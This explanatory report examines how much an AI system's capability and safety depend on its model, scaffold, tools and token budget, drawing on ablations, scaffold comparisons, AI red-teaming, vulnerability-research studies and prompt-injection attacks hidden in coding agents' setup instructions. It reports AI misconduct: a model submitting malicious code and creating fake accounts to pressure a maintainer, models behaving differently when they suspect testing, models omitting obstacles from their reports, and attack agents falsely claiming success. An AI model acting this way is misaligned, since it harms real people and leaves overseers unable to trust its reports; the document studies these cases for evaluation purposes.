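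Liu puts more weight on the ratio between the two gains. The median ratio was 0.52, whereas diminishing returns would require at least 1. But the ratio of two small, noisy gains will often fall below 1 even if the effects are additive.

Some of the most striking interactions also shrink when the runs are repeated. In Liu's single run of all 32 combinations, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. Over ten runs, the loss averaged only 0.018. The scaffold with all four parts averaged 0.170 instead of 0.254, barely above the 0.160 that the scaffold without structured reasoning scored in its one run.

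The largest interaction in the study was a Harsanyi dividend of 0.175 for tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Its confidence interval, from 0.004 to 0.352, barely excludes zero, and Liu treats the result as exploratory. The three together scored 0.271, slightly less than the 0.284 that tool use scored alone in the same run. The three pairs within the trio have negative dividends that sum to −0.24, so most of the trio's positive dividend merely offsets the interference within those pairs. A safety evaluator who saw only the 0.175 would greatly overestimate the combination's strength.

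On Liu's mathematics problems, adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best score of all. These results contradict Liu's claims that every single addition to tool use made performance worse on these problems and that developers can't find the best scaffold by adding one part at a time. A step-by-step search can miss a combination in principle, as the counterexample to Spera's shortcut shows, but here it finds the best one.

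These tests used small models and harmless questions, mostly in single runs. They could not show whether the parts interact more strongly in a long cyberattack, where a failure at one step can ruin the rest.

### Dividing an increase in cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used Shapley values to divide a risk among the stages that lead to harm. They described nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by top-level state groups. For each they calculated the expected yearly damage as

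number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They estimated each factor once with little or no use of AI and once with AI, and asked how much of the change in damage came from each factor. Because the factors multiply, they took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A factor then adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is just

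log (value with AI / value without AI)

No factor dominated across the nine attacks. A factor that accounted for most of the change in one attack could have an insignificant or even negative effect in another, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This counts against the common assumption that AI matters mainly through one channel, such as the number of attacks.

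The estimates are weak. Nine human experts judged only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and language models simulating experts supplied the numbers for the rest. In the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the humans estimated much larger increases in risk than the models produced. Some of the negative contributions probably come from the method, since the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

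The logarithms also remove a kind of interaction that matters to victims. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, so that damage rises from 1 unit to 6. On the logarithmic scale, the first change accounts for 39% of the increase and the second for 61%, with no interaction. Measured in money, doubling the attackers alone adds 1 unit and tripling their success alone adds 2, but both together add 5. The extra 2 units arise only when both changes happen, so preventing either change would avoid them.

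### Objections to Shapley values

Most criticism of Shapley values comes from research on explaining a single model's predictions, where the "players" are inputs such as a loan applicant's income and age. Much of that criticism also applies when the players are the parts of an AI system.

A common complaint is that the values depend on the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that measuring from a fixed baseline is simple, but choosing an appropriate one is difficult. If everyone in the worked example already has the better model, it becomes part of the baseline. The tool's value then rises from 21.7 to 35 points and the scaffold's from 11.7 to 20, although no test result has changed. The complaint is close to Lewontin's objection to dividing the causes of a trait.

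Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that such choices make the uniqueness result for Shapley values meaningless, because researchers can set up the calculation in many ways and get very different answers. They propose stating one baseline explicitly, and a uniqueness proof then holds. In safety work, a natural baseline is often whatever the attacker already has. Two attackers may have different resources, in which case there are two correct sets of values.

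The attribution also depends on the scale used for the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between probabilities, log-odds and yes-or-no decisions could change which input ranked as most important and whether an input's Shapley value was positive or negative.

The values also depend on how someone divides the system into parts. In the letter-writing fraud, all four parts are necessary, so each gets 25%. If an engineer splits the scaffold into two programs that are both necessary, each of the five parts gets 20%. The model's share falls to 20% and the scaffold's total rises to 40%, although only the organization of the code has changed. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a redundant copy of one input to a calculation can similarly change the values of all the other inputs. An evaluator can reduce this problem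 by counting as separate parts only things that someone could actually withhold or replace, and by fixing the list before running any tests.

A third difficulty is that the formula requires scores for combinations that may make no sense. A tool with no loop to run it does nothing, and a scaffold with no model isn't an AI system at all. Deleting parts can also cause problems like the missing command for submitting answers in Liu's work. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, replace parts instead. Their agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all of which run on a small Llama model by default. They swap a stronger model into every possible selection of the four, which gives 16 working agents. This is a good practical solution, and the worked example also uses it. However, every value is relative to the default, so a module scores low if the small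 model already does that job well, even if the agent would fail without it.

The number of systems to test is a more ordinary problem. Five parts require 32 systems, but 20 require more than a million. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which values the individual steps of an agent's written manual, reduces the number of runs by choosing combinations based on where the results are still uncertain. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates values from the record of a single run, using a language model to judge which pieces of text contributed to the result. However, this can't replace running the system without a part to test whether the danger would remain.

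The SkillShapley experiments also give some evidence for Shapley values. Testing steps alone or removing them one at a time left many steps tied, but their Shapley values differed, and removing the steps with the highest values clearly hurt performance. However, the steps' effects were largely additive, which is when averaging over contexts loses the least information.

The deepest disagreement is about whether to average at all. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging over every possible comparison is sensible, because some comparisons matter to people more than others. One reply, which they attribute to Frye and colleagues, is to count only the orders that fit what we know about causes. Companies usually release a model before others build tools for it, so an evaluator might count only the orders in which the model comes first. In the worked example, this gives the model 5 points, the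 tool 35 and the scaffold 20.

If the tool and scaffold were already available and the better model came last, the same rule would give the model 55 points, the tool 5 and the scaffold nothing. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior assumptions a significant limitation. Using the same eight test results, the model's developer and the tool's maker could each cite a defensible calculation in which the other's product supplied most of the danger.

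## What controlled experiments show about scaffolds

Liu's test of all 32 combinations relied mostly on small models. Other researchers have used a simpler design to test much stronger models. They keep the model and the tasks the same, change the scaffold, and compare the results. Most of these experiments measure ability, and some measure how safely a system behaves.

### Three scaffolds and five models

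Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. Answering them takes web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 53 questions of Level 1 and the 86 harder ones of Level 2, with three attempts at each, and published the hypotheses before collecting any data. The three scaffolds were:

- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and calling tools in a single loop, much as Codex does.
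- **Planner-actor-rater.** The same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back.
- **Planner-then-executor.** The model writes a complete plan without using any tools. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software fault ended early.

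| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus has the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points. An evaluator who tested it only with ReAct would have reported that it fails almost half of these questions, although it can answer more than four in five with another scaffold.

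The 28-point gap depends on how one counts the runs lost to the software fault, which affected only Anthropic's models. The fault ended 43 of 258 runs for Opus with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as wrong and 31 if they all count as successes. Starace regards 28 as the corrected figure, which assumes that the lost runs would have gone as well as the others. That seems optimistic, because the fault occurred after the software had deleted old web addresses from a long history, and long runs are probably more common on hard questions.

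A more serious problem is that the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser that kept its place between calls, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points measure a change of scaffold and a change of tools together. Starace acknowledges this and notes that only the planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor scaffolds allow a clean comparison. Between those two, the gap at Level 2 is 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Opus therefore has the largest headline gap but the smallest gap when the tools are equal. Scaffolding may still matter for Opus, because both of these scaffolds make a plan first and ReAct doesn't, but these data can't show how much of the 28 points came from planning and how much from the tools.

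Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. At Level 1 the three Anthropic models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Starace counts the prediction as false. That conclusion changes when the tools are equal, because Haiku is then far more sensitive to the scaffold than the other two models at both levels.

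The gap is also a poor statistic for small effects. It is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and chance alone will make it positive. Starace calls GPT-5.5's 6-point gap at Level 2 borderline evidence because its confidence interval narrowly excludes zero, but the interval for such a statistic nearly always excludes zero. In Starace's pairwise comparisons of GPT-5.5's scaffolds, none of the differences is distinguishable from zero.

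Starace departed from the original plan and ran every model with its reasoning mode off, because reasoning made costs unpredictable. A model that reasons at length before it acts may already do much of what a planning scaffold makes it do. The planning scaffolds' advantage could therefore be smaller in ordinary use, where reasoning is usually on.

At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed partway through, ReAct still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. Starace suggests that a rater can catch an error and that a written plan can still be usable after one, but tested neither explanation. The different tools may also matter, since a browser can take several calls to find what a search returns in one.

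### How much of the variation comes from the scaffold?

For Starace's 15 scores in the table, differences between models account for about three quarters of the variance and differences between scaffolds for about an eighth. The remaining eighth comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and from noise.

Leaving out Haiku, the weakest model, lowers the models' share to 24% and raises the scaffolds' share to 54%. This illustrates Lewontin's objection, since only the list of models has changed.

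Changing the scaffold may affect models' rankings less than their scores. According to Starace, Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, but the order of the systems stayed stable. Starace's own table fits this only in part. Sonnet comes fourth and Haiku last with every scaffold, but each scaffold has a different winner: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini with planner-then-executor. The differences at the top are small enough that chance could explain some of the changes in order.

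A stable ranking helps a customer choose between models. It is much less useful for assessing a dangerous capability, because a developer has to know whether a system passes a threshold, and every system in the ranking might pass it with a better scaffold.

### Other measurements of ability

Earlier work also found differences as large as Starace's. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compared low and high elicitation on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Starace reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

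An earlier experiment found a much smaller gain from scaffolding. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions. With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5%. A version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools scored 30%. METR then improved the scaffold in stages, adding better tools and finally a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

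OpenAI's further training changed the weights, so the 25-point difference between the raw and trained versions comes from the model. That difference may overstate the effect of training, because METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the raw version. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model well as an agent, it is hard to increase the model's abilities dramatically through scaffolding. That was a reasonable conclusion from a GPT-4 result, but the result isn't good evidence about models several generations later.

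METR also found that a scaffold can easily lower performance. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. A large gap between two scaffolds may therefore mean that one is unusually good or that the other is unusually bad. The distinction matters less for a safety test, since the higher score is the better evidence of what the model can do in either case. But anyone who wants to credit the better scaffold with improving performance needs to know which explanation is right.

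An evaluator can also distort a comparison between models by putting more work into some than others. Starace notes that in its later research on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others.

Two comparisons, from software engineering and tool use, suggest that the choice among competent scaffolds often has a modest effect on the average score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by no more than 8 points across scaffolds. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) used 570 cases to compare the scaffold associated with each model's family to Inspect, a general evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the difference in success was too small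 to distinguish clearly from zero.

Two scaffolds can have similar success rates but succeed on different cases. In *From Evidence to Action*, Qwen succeeded in at least two of three attempts on 75 cases only with its own scaffold, and on 59 other cases only with Inspect. The results therefore differed on 134 cases, or 23.5%, although the totals differed by just 16. Some of this is due to chance, because if a system has an even chance of succeeding on each attempt at a case, two identical sets of three attempts will give different results about half the time. To find out how much of the difference comes from the scaffold, an evaluator would also have to run two sets of attempts with the same scaffold and see how often their results differ.

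If the disagreement is real, it matters for safety because a model might fail a particular dangerous task in the evaluator's scaffold but complete it in a customer's, even though both scaffolds have the same average score.

### Why the budget matters

An agent's score also depends on how long it may work. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns, the time or the cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' security, gave recent models much higher limits than usual on private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

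Older models usually stopped making progress early, so a tight limit made little difference to their results. AISI found, however, that models released around November 2025 kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Runs with the 50-million limit were not especially expensive, averaging about $10. But success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before.

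This makes the budget a confound, a third factor that can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the scaffold. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds 5 points, and two scaffolds organise a task equally well, but one uses four times as many tokens because it keeps sending the model long instructions. With the same token limit, that scaffold gets through a quarter as much work. This is equivalent to losing two doublings, so it scores 10 points lower. An evaluator might conclude that it organises the task less well, when it only uses more tokens. Raising its limit fourfold would remove the difference.

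Scaffolds do differ in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev found that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, although pass rates were close. METR's scaffold with a second model used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps. The token limit probably didn't hold METR's agents back, since they had stopped improving before they reached it.

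Limiting turns instead of tokens creates the opposite problem, because it favours scaffolds that do more in each turn. No single limit is fair to every scaffold, so a comparison is more informative if the evaluator reports success rates at several budgets. If one scaffold leads at every budget, its advantage goes beyond efficiency. If the success rates converge at large enough budgets, the scaffolds differ in efficiency but not in what they ultimately enable.

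The effect of the budget also depends on the scaffold and the model. AISI's agents could use 50 million tokens only because their scaffold compressed the history to fit the context window. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of scaffold design and model ability, but with the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. This suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. To measure the scaffold's contribution as well, AISI would have had to vary the compression along with the model and the budget.

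### Does a scaffold change how safely a model behaves?

A model could keep its abilities in a new scaffold and still behave differently. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with six models, four safety benchmarks and four configurations. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users' opinions to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed the 60,112 that remained after excluding empty responses and records that used the wrong model or prompt.

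In the baseline, the model answered each question directly. A ReAct scaffold let it use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it. A map-reduce scaffold split each question into parts, processed the parts in separate model calls, and combined the results in a final call.

| | Safe or correct responses | Change from baseline |
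|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat any change within 2 points as practically equivalent to no change. The changes from ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds both fell within that range. Map-reduce looks harmful, producing one more unsafe or incorrect response for every 14 questions.

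Much of that apparent harm came from the format of the questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and when the map-reduce scaffold split a question, it usually left the answer options out of the prompts to the intermediate calls. The final call received the options and had to match them to answers written without them. Gringras recorded what each call received and found signs of answer options in only 8 of 423 prompts to the intermediate calls, although half of the original questions contained them.

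Gringras then put the options back into every intermediate prompt and reran 200 questions on bias and truthfulness with five models. Across the five models, 854 of 1,000 responses were safe or correct when the models answered directly, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but the share ranged from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to zero for Llama 4.

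The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have had its own effect, so Gringras warns against calling 60% of the harm an artefact and the other 40% real. The unrecovered part could also have several causes, and the test covered only two of the four benchmarks.

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options, and they scored higher on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy when they answered in their own words. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 90% on the bias questions with options and 99% without. Different scoring methods may explain some of that difference, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others. But the experiment suggests that the map-reduce scaffold lowered scores by using one format for the intermediate work and another for the final answer, rather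 than simply by removing the answer options.

The loss of information is a real defect for anyone who runs a customer service system on a map-reduce scaffold, because it could damage answers to customers just as it damaged answers on the test. But the result doesn't show that splitting up a task makes a model more biased or less honest.

The reassuring results for the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds need as much caution. In the ReAct configuration, the scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, and about three quarters of the recorded runs used none. For most questions, the ReAct scaffold therefore only added some instructions. The small effect is unsurprising, and we can infer almost nothing from it about an agent that spends hours with a shell and an internet connection.

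With the critic in the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer. It rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose passage doesn't contain the answer, where the right response is that one can't tell. Gains on truthfulness and sycophancy offset most of the drop in the overall average.

The wording of the critic's instructions is a likely cause. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and only made the instructions to look for bias more forceful. The most forceful version lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by between 2 points (Opus) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2). A few sentences in a scaffold can therefore change a model's behaviour, so two scaffolds with the same structure may have different effects.

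The same scaffold also had opposite effects on different models. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across all the data, scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and benchmark choice explained 15.1%. As with Starace's models, these shares depend on what the experiment included. The scaffold share can also be small when individual effects are large, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

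These results give some support to the view that propensities stay much the same when a scaffold preserves the question, at least on average and in tests made up of questions. The suspicion in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* concerns systems that act, so testing it requires evidence from those systems.

### Agents that attack and agents under attack

Lasso Security, a cybersecurity company, built an AI attacker and varied only the scaffold that ran it. The two scaffolds were deepagents, an open-source framework, and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026), five models each attempted 20 missions five times with each scaffold, for a total of 1,000 attacks. The missions were to extract hidden instructions, private data or harmful content from simulated applications in fields such as finance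 and healthcare. The attacker's only tool sent messages to its target.

*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) compares red teaming results in two scaffolds, deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK. Averaged over the five models, the scaffolds were almost equally successful, but with Kimi K2.6 the attacker succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude Agent SDK. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had similar totals, but it was better at extracting hidden instructions in one scaffold and at eliciting harmful content in the other.

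Kimi's performance collapsed because of a compatibility problem. The Claude Agent SDK sends its requests in Anthropic's format, so Lasso had to put a translation program between it and the other companies' models. With the translator, Kimi's attacks lasted 1 turn on average, compared with 14.3 turns in deepagents. The failure shows that this model, scaffold and translator don't work well together, but it is very weak evidence about whether the Claude Agent SDK plans attacks better or worse than deepagents. Counting the translator as a separate component, as the definitions in this field allow, would have made that clear from the start.

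The scaffold also changed the chance that a safeguard stops an attempt, which is one factor in the three-factor formula for harm. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which handled all the requests, blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents on four missions. It blocked none on the same missions from the Claude Agent SDK, which formats its requests differently. An evaluator who looked only at the final success rates could have mistaken the effect of this blocking for a difference in ability.

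TechTalks reports that 155 of the 303 successes the attackers claimed were false. A comparison that lets agents grade themselves could therefore show a difference between scaffolds when the agents differ only in how readily they claim success.

Scaffolds matter at least as much when the agent is attacked. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) hid attacks in the setup instructions of software projects and gave them to coding agents. The same Claude Opus model, given the same project, detected one of the attacks in all 10 runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The paper's explanation is that Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on signs of an attack, while Copilot runs the command and reports afterwards.

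The experiment shows that the scaffold made the difference in this case. It is weaker evidence that the pause was responsible, because the two products differ in other ways, including their prompts. The result reversed on a different attack, which a Claude Sonnet model detected in every run in Copilot and in none in Claude Code. Neither scaffold is safer in general, and a company that switched scaffolds because of one attack might become more exposed to another.

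*HarnessSafe* (2026) allows a rough comparison between the effects of model and scaffold. It tests attacks that leave something behind in an agent's working environment and take effect later. With Claude Code as the scaffold, overall safety scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 across models, a spread of 36 points. One model, GPT-5.6-Sol, also ran in Codex, where it scored 62.3, compared with 39.4 in Claude Code. That difference of about 23 points is well over half the spread between models. Only one model ran in both scaffolds, so it is impossible to tell whether a difference this large is typical. GPT-5.6-Sol may suit Codex unusually well because OpenAI makes both.

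### Tracing something an agent did

The experiments so far make a change and look for its effect, but investigators of an incident have to work backwards from the conduct to its causes. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario with changes and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

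One change was to tell the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, this should have lowered the attack rate, but the rate did not fall. The model also often said that such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked it separately. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

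The institute also ran newer Claude models in the scenario, and they attacked less. Since the scenario was the same, this suggests that the difference comes from the model. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. They may have a weaker tendency to attack, or they may be quicker to suspect that someone is watching, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which.

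Neither comparison changes the scaffold, so neither measures what it contributed. The original test also ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Without internet access, the code could not have reached the project, however strong the model's tendency to attack. The model is a fair explanation for why Mythos 5 attacked more than its successors, but only part of the explanation for why a real maintainer received malicious code.

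A change to one component can remedy a fault in another. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The comparison was between models, so the change lies in the weights. OpenAI then added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions.

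This success doesn't show that the scaffold was at fault. The added instructions suppressed the behaviour, but their earlier absence may not be what made the new models differ from the old one. Because the fix is in the scaffold, it protects only people who use Codex. Someone who runs GPT-6.2 in another scaffold gets the model's tendency without Codex's instructions, and has to add similar ones.

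### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

Several results fit the expectation that a better model needs less help from its scaffold. In Starace's data, the gap between scaffolds at Level 1 falls steadily from Haiku to Opus, and with equal tools Haiku is by far the most sensitive of the three models at both levels. In Liu's experiments, going from tool use alone to the full scaffold hurt a small Llama model but not Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the scaffold barely affected Claude Sonnet 5 in Lasso's tests.

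Other results suggest that scaffolds have a larger effect on stronger models. At Level 2, Opus had the largest gap in Starace's study, if we set aside the difference in tools. If the effect of scaffolds declined steadily, it should have been larger in 2024 than in 2026, but METR's improvements to its scaffold added only 8 points to GPT-4, a far weaker model than any of Starace's. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget, so they benefit more from a scaffold that can sustain a long run. In Gringras's experiment, without a scaffold, Opus 4.6 had the second-highest safety score of the six models, but it lost the most with map-reduce.

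For ability, some of the conflict may come from comparing models on the same tasks. Suppose a scaffold catches half of all mistakes, so that it halves the failure rate at each step. A weaker model goes from 90% success per step to 95%, and a stronger one from 99% to 99.5%. If every step must succeed, their chances of finishing are:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 12% → 36% | 82% → 90% |
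| 200 steps | 0% → 0% | 13% → 37% |

On the short task, the scaffold adds 24 points to the weaker model and 8 to the stronger one, which has little room to improve. On the long task, it adds 24 points to the stronger model and almost nothing to the weaker one, which fails with or without it. The scaffold does the same thing in all four cases. As models improved, evaluators would see the scaffold's effect shrink if they kept using the short task, but not if they moved on to longer ones.

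Starace considers a similar explanation for the difference between Levels 1 and 2, but the data can't confirm it. The explanation does suggest that scaffolds will have large effects on tasks that a model can almost do. These tasks matter most for a dangerous capability, because a model that fails them by a wide margin is not yet a threat, and almost any test will detect the capability in a model that passes them easily.

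No such ceiling applies to the behavioural results. A model's response to the scaffold determines whether a critic's instructions make it too cautious, or whether a pause before each command lets it stop an attack. There is no obvious reason why this should matter less as models become more capable. The evidence on ability does not fully support either side of the argument. The effect of a given scaffold eventually shrinks on a fixed set of tasks, but nobody has shown that it shrinks on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. A proper test would give successive models the same scaffolds, tools and range of budgets, on tasks chosen to be equally hard for each model.

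## The dispute over Claude Mythos and smaller models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model also found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working attack, both without human help.

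Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". If he is right, withholding one model gives limited protection, because others can build a similar system around a model that anyone can download.

### Five stages of vulnerability research

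Fort objects that Anthropic presented several abilities as one. He divides the work into five stages:

1. *Scanning*: going through a large codebase to pick out the code worth examining.
2. *Detection*: seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code.
3. *Triage*: separating real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious they are.
4. *Repair*: writing a correct fix.
5. *Exploitation*: turning a flaw into a working attack.

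A defender needs the first four, while an attacker can skip the repair.

Anthropic also used a scaffold, which Carlini and colleagues call simple. The scaffold ran Claude Code on a copy of the program, cut off from the internet. The scaffold had the model first rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with those the model had rated highest, and could run the program to test for suspected flaws. A final copy of the model checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

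### What happens when someone hands over the right code

Fort extracted the code containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws that Anthropic had reported. He gave this code to eight cheap models, with some context about what it did, and asked each for an assessment in a single query without tools. Some prompts also hinted at the kind of error to consider.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning and Kimi K2 recovered part of it, but Qwen3 32B classified the code as sound.

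After a critic raised the question, Fort also tested the repaired FreeBSD code. Six of the seven models called it vulnerable at least once, and three did so in all three runs. This weakens the perfect score on the original code, because models that call everything vulnerable would also get eight out of eight. The three models that were wrong in every run fail Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, since repairing the code did not change their verdict. They explained the original flaw largely correctly, so they hadn't simply guessed, but someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't have relied on them.

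Fort says the experiment does not show that open models can find and exploit the flaw on their own, and that the scores are an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unaided scan. He defends the design by arguing that a good scaffold would give the models such isolated code anyway.

That defence assumes the point in dispute. Scanning is what produces the isolated code, so giving a model that code also gives it a lot of information about the task. FreeBSD's kernel has roughly 35,000 files, so naming the right one provides about 15 bits of information (log₂ 35,000), and naming the right function provides more. Fort's experiment shows that many models can detect a straightforward flaw once they have the right code, but not whether the ability to find that code comes from the model, the scaffold or both.

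### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gives some idea of how much the narrowing helps. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran five models eight times each on the same two flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. For FreeBSD, the table shows the number of runs in which a model put the right function first and explained part of how the flaw works.

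| | Whole file | Faulty function only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, never did this when given the whole file, and did so at most three times when given only the function. On OpenBSD, only one of the 40 whole-file runs put the right function first.

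Semgrep concluded that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", but in its own tests GPT-5.4 succeeded twice, and Opus named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, though only after naming something else first. Eight runs is also a small number, since a model that succeeds in 31% of runs will fail all eight about 5% of the time. Semgrep did not test Mythos, so we don't know how it would have done with the same prompt and eight attempts.

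Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw. The model had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Vidoc ran Opus in an open-source coding agent, and it succeeded in all three runs, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. GPT-5.4 failed all three times with the same agent. A better scaffold may explain Opus's better result, but the two companies' tests also differed in other ways, including their prompts.

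### Different models in the same scaffold

XBOW sells a system that attacks live websites, with the owners' permission, to find their weaknesses. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how XBOW put Mythos into that system and tested it on web applications with known flaws. A run counted as a success only if the system showed it could exploit the flaw, which excludes false alarms.

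Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Since XBOW kept its system the same, the improvement came from the model. Ziegler doesn't give the miss rates behind those percentages, so a 42% reduction could mean going from 50 misses in 100 to 29, or from 5 to about 3. Mythos had a smaller lead over GPT-5.5 and was not the best choice at equal estimated cost.

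XBOW also varied what the models could access. Taking away the live website hurt performance more than taking away the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Ziegler calls a model "a brain without a body". Even a model that is exceptionally good at reading code needs access to a running site.

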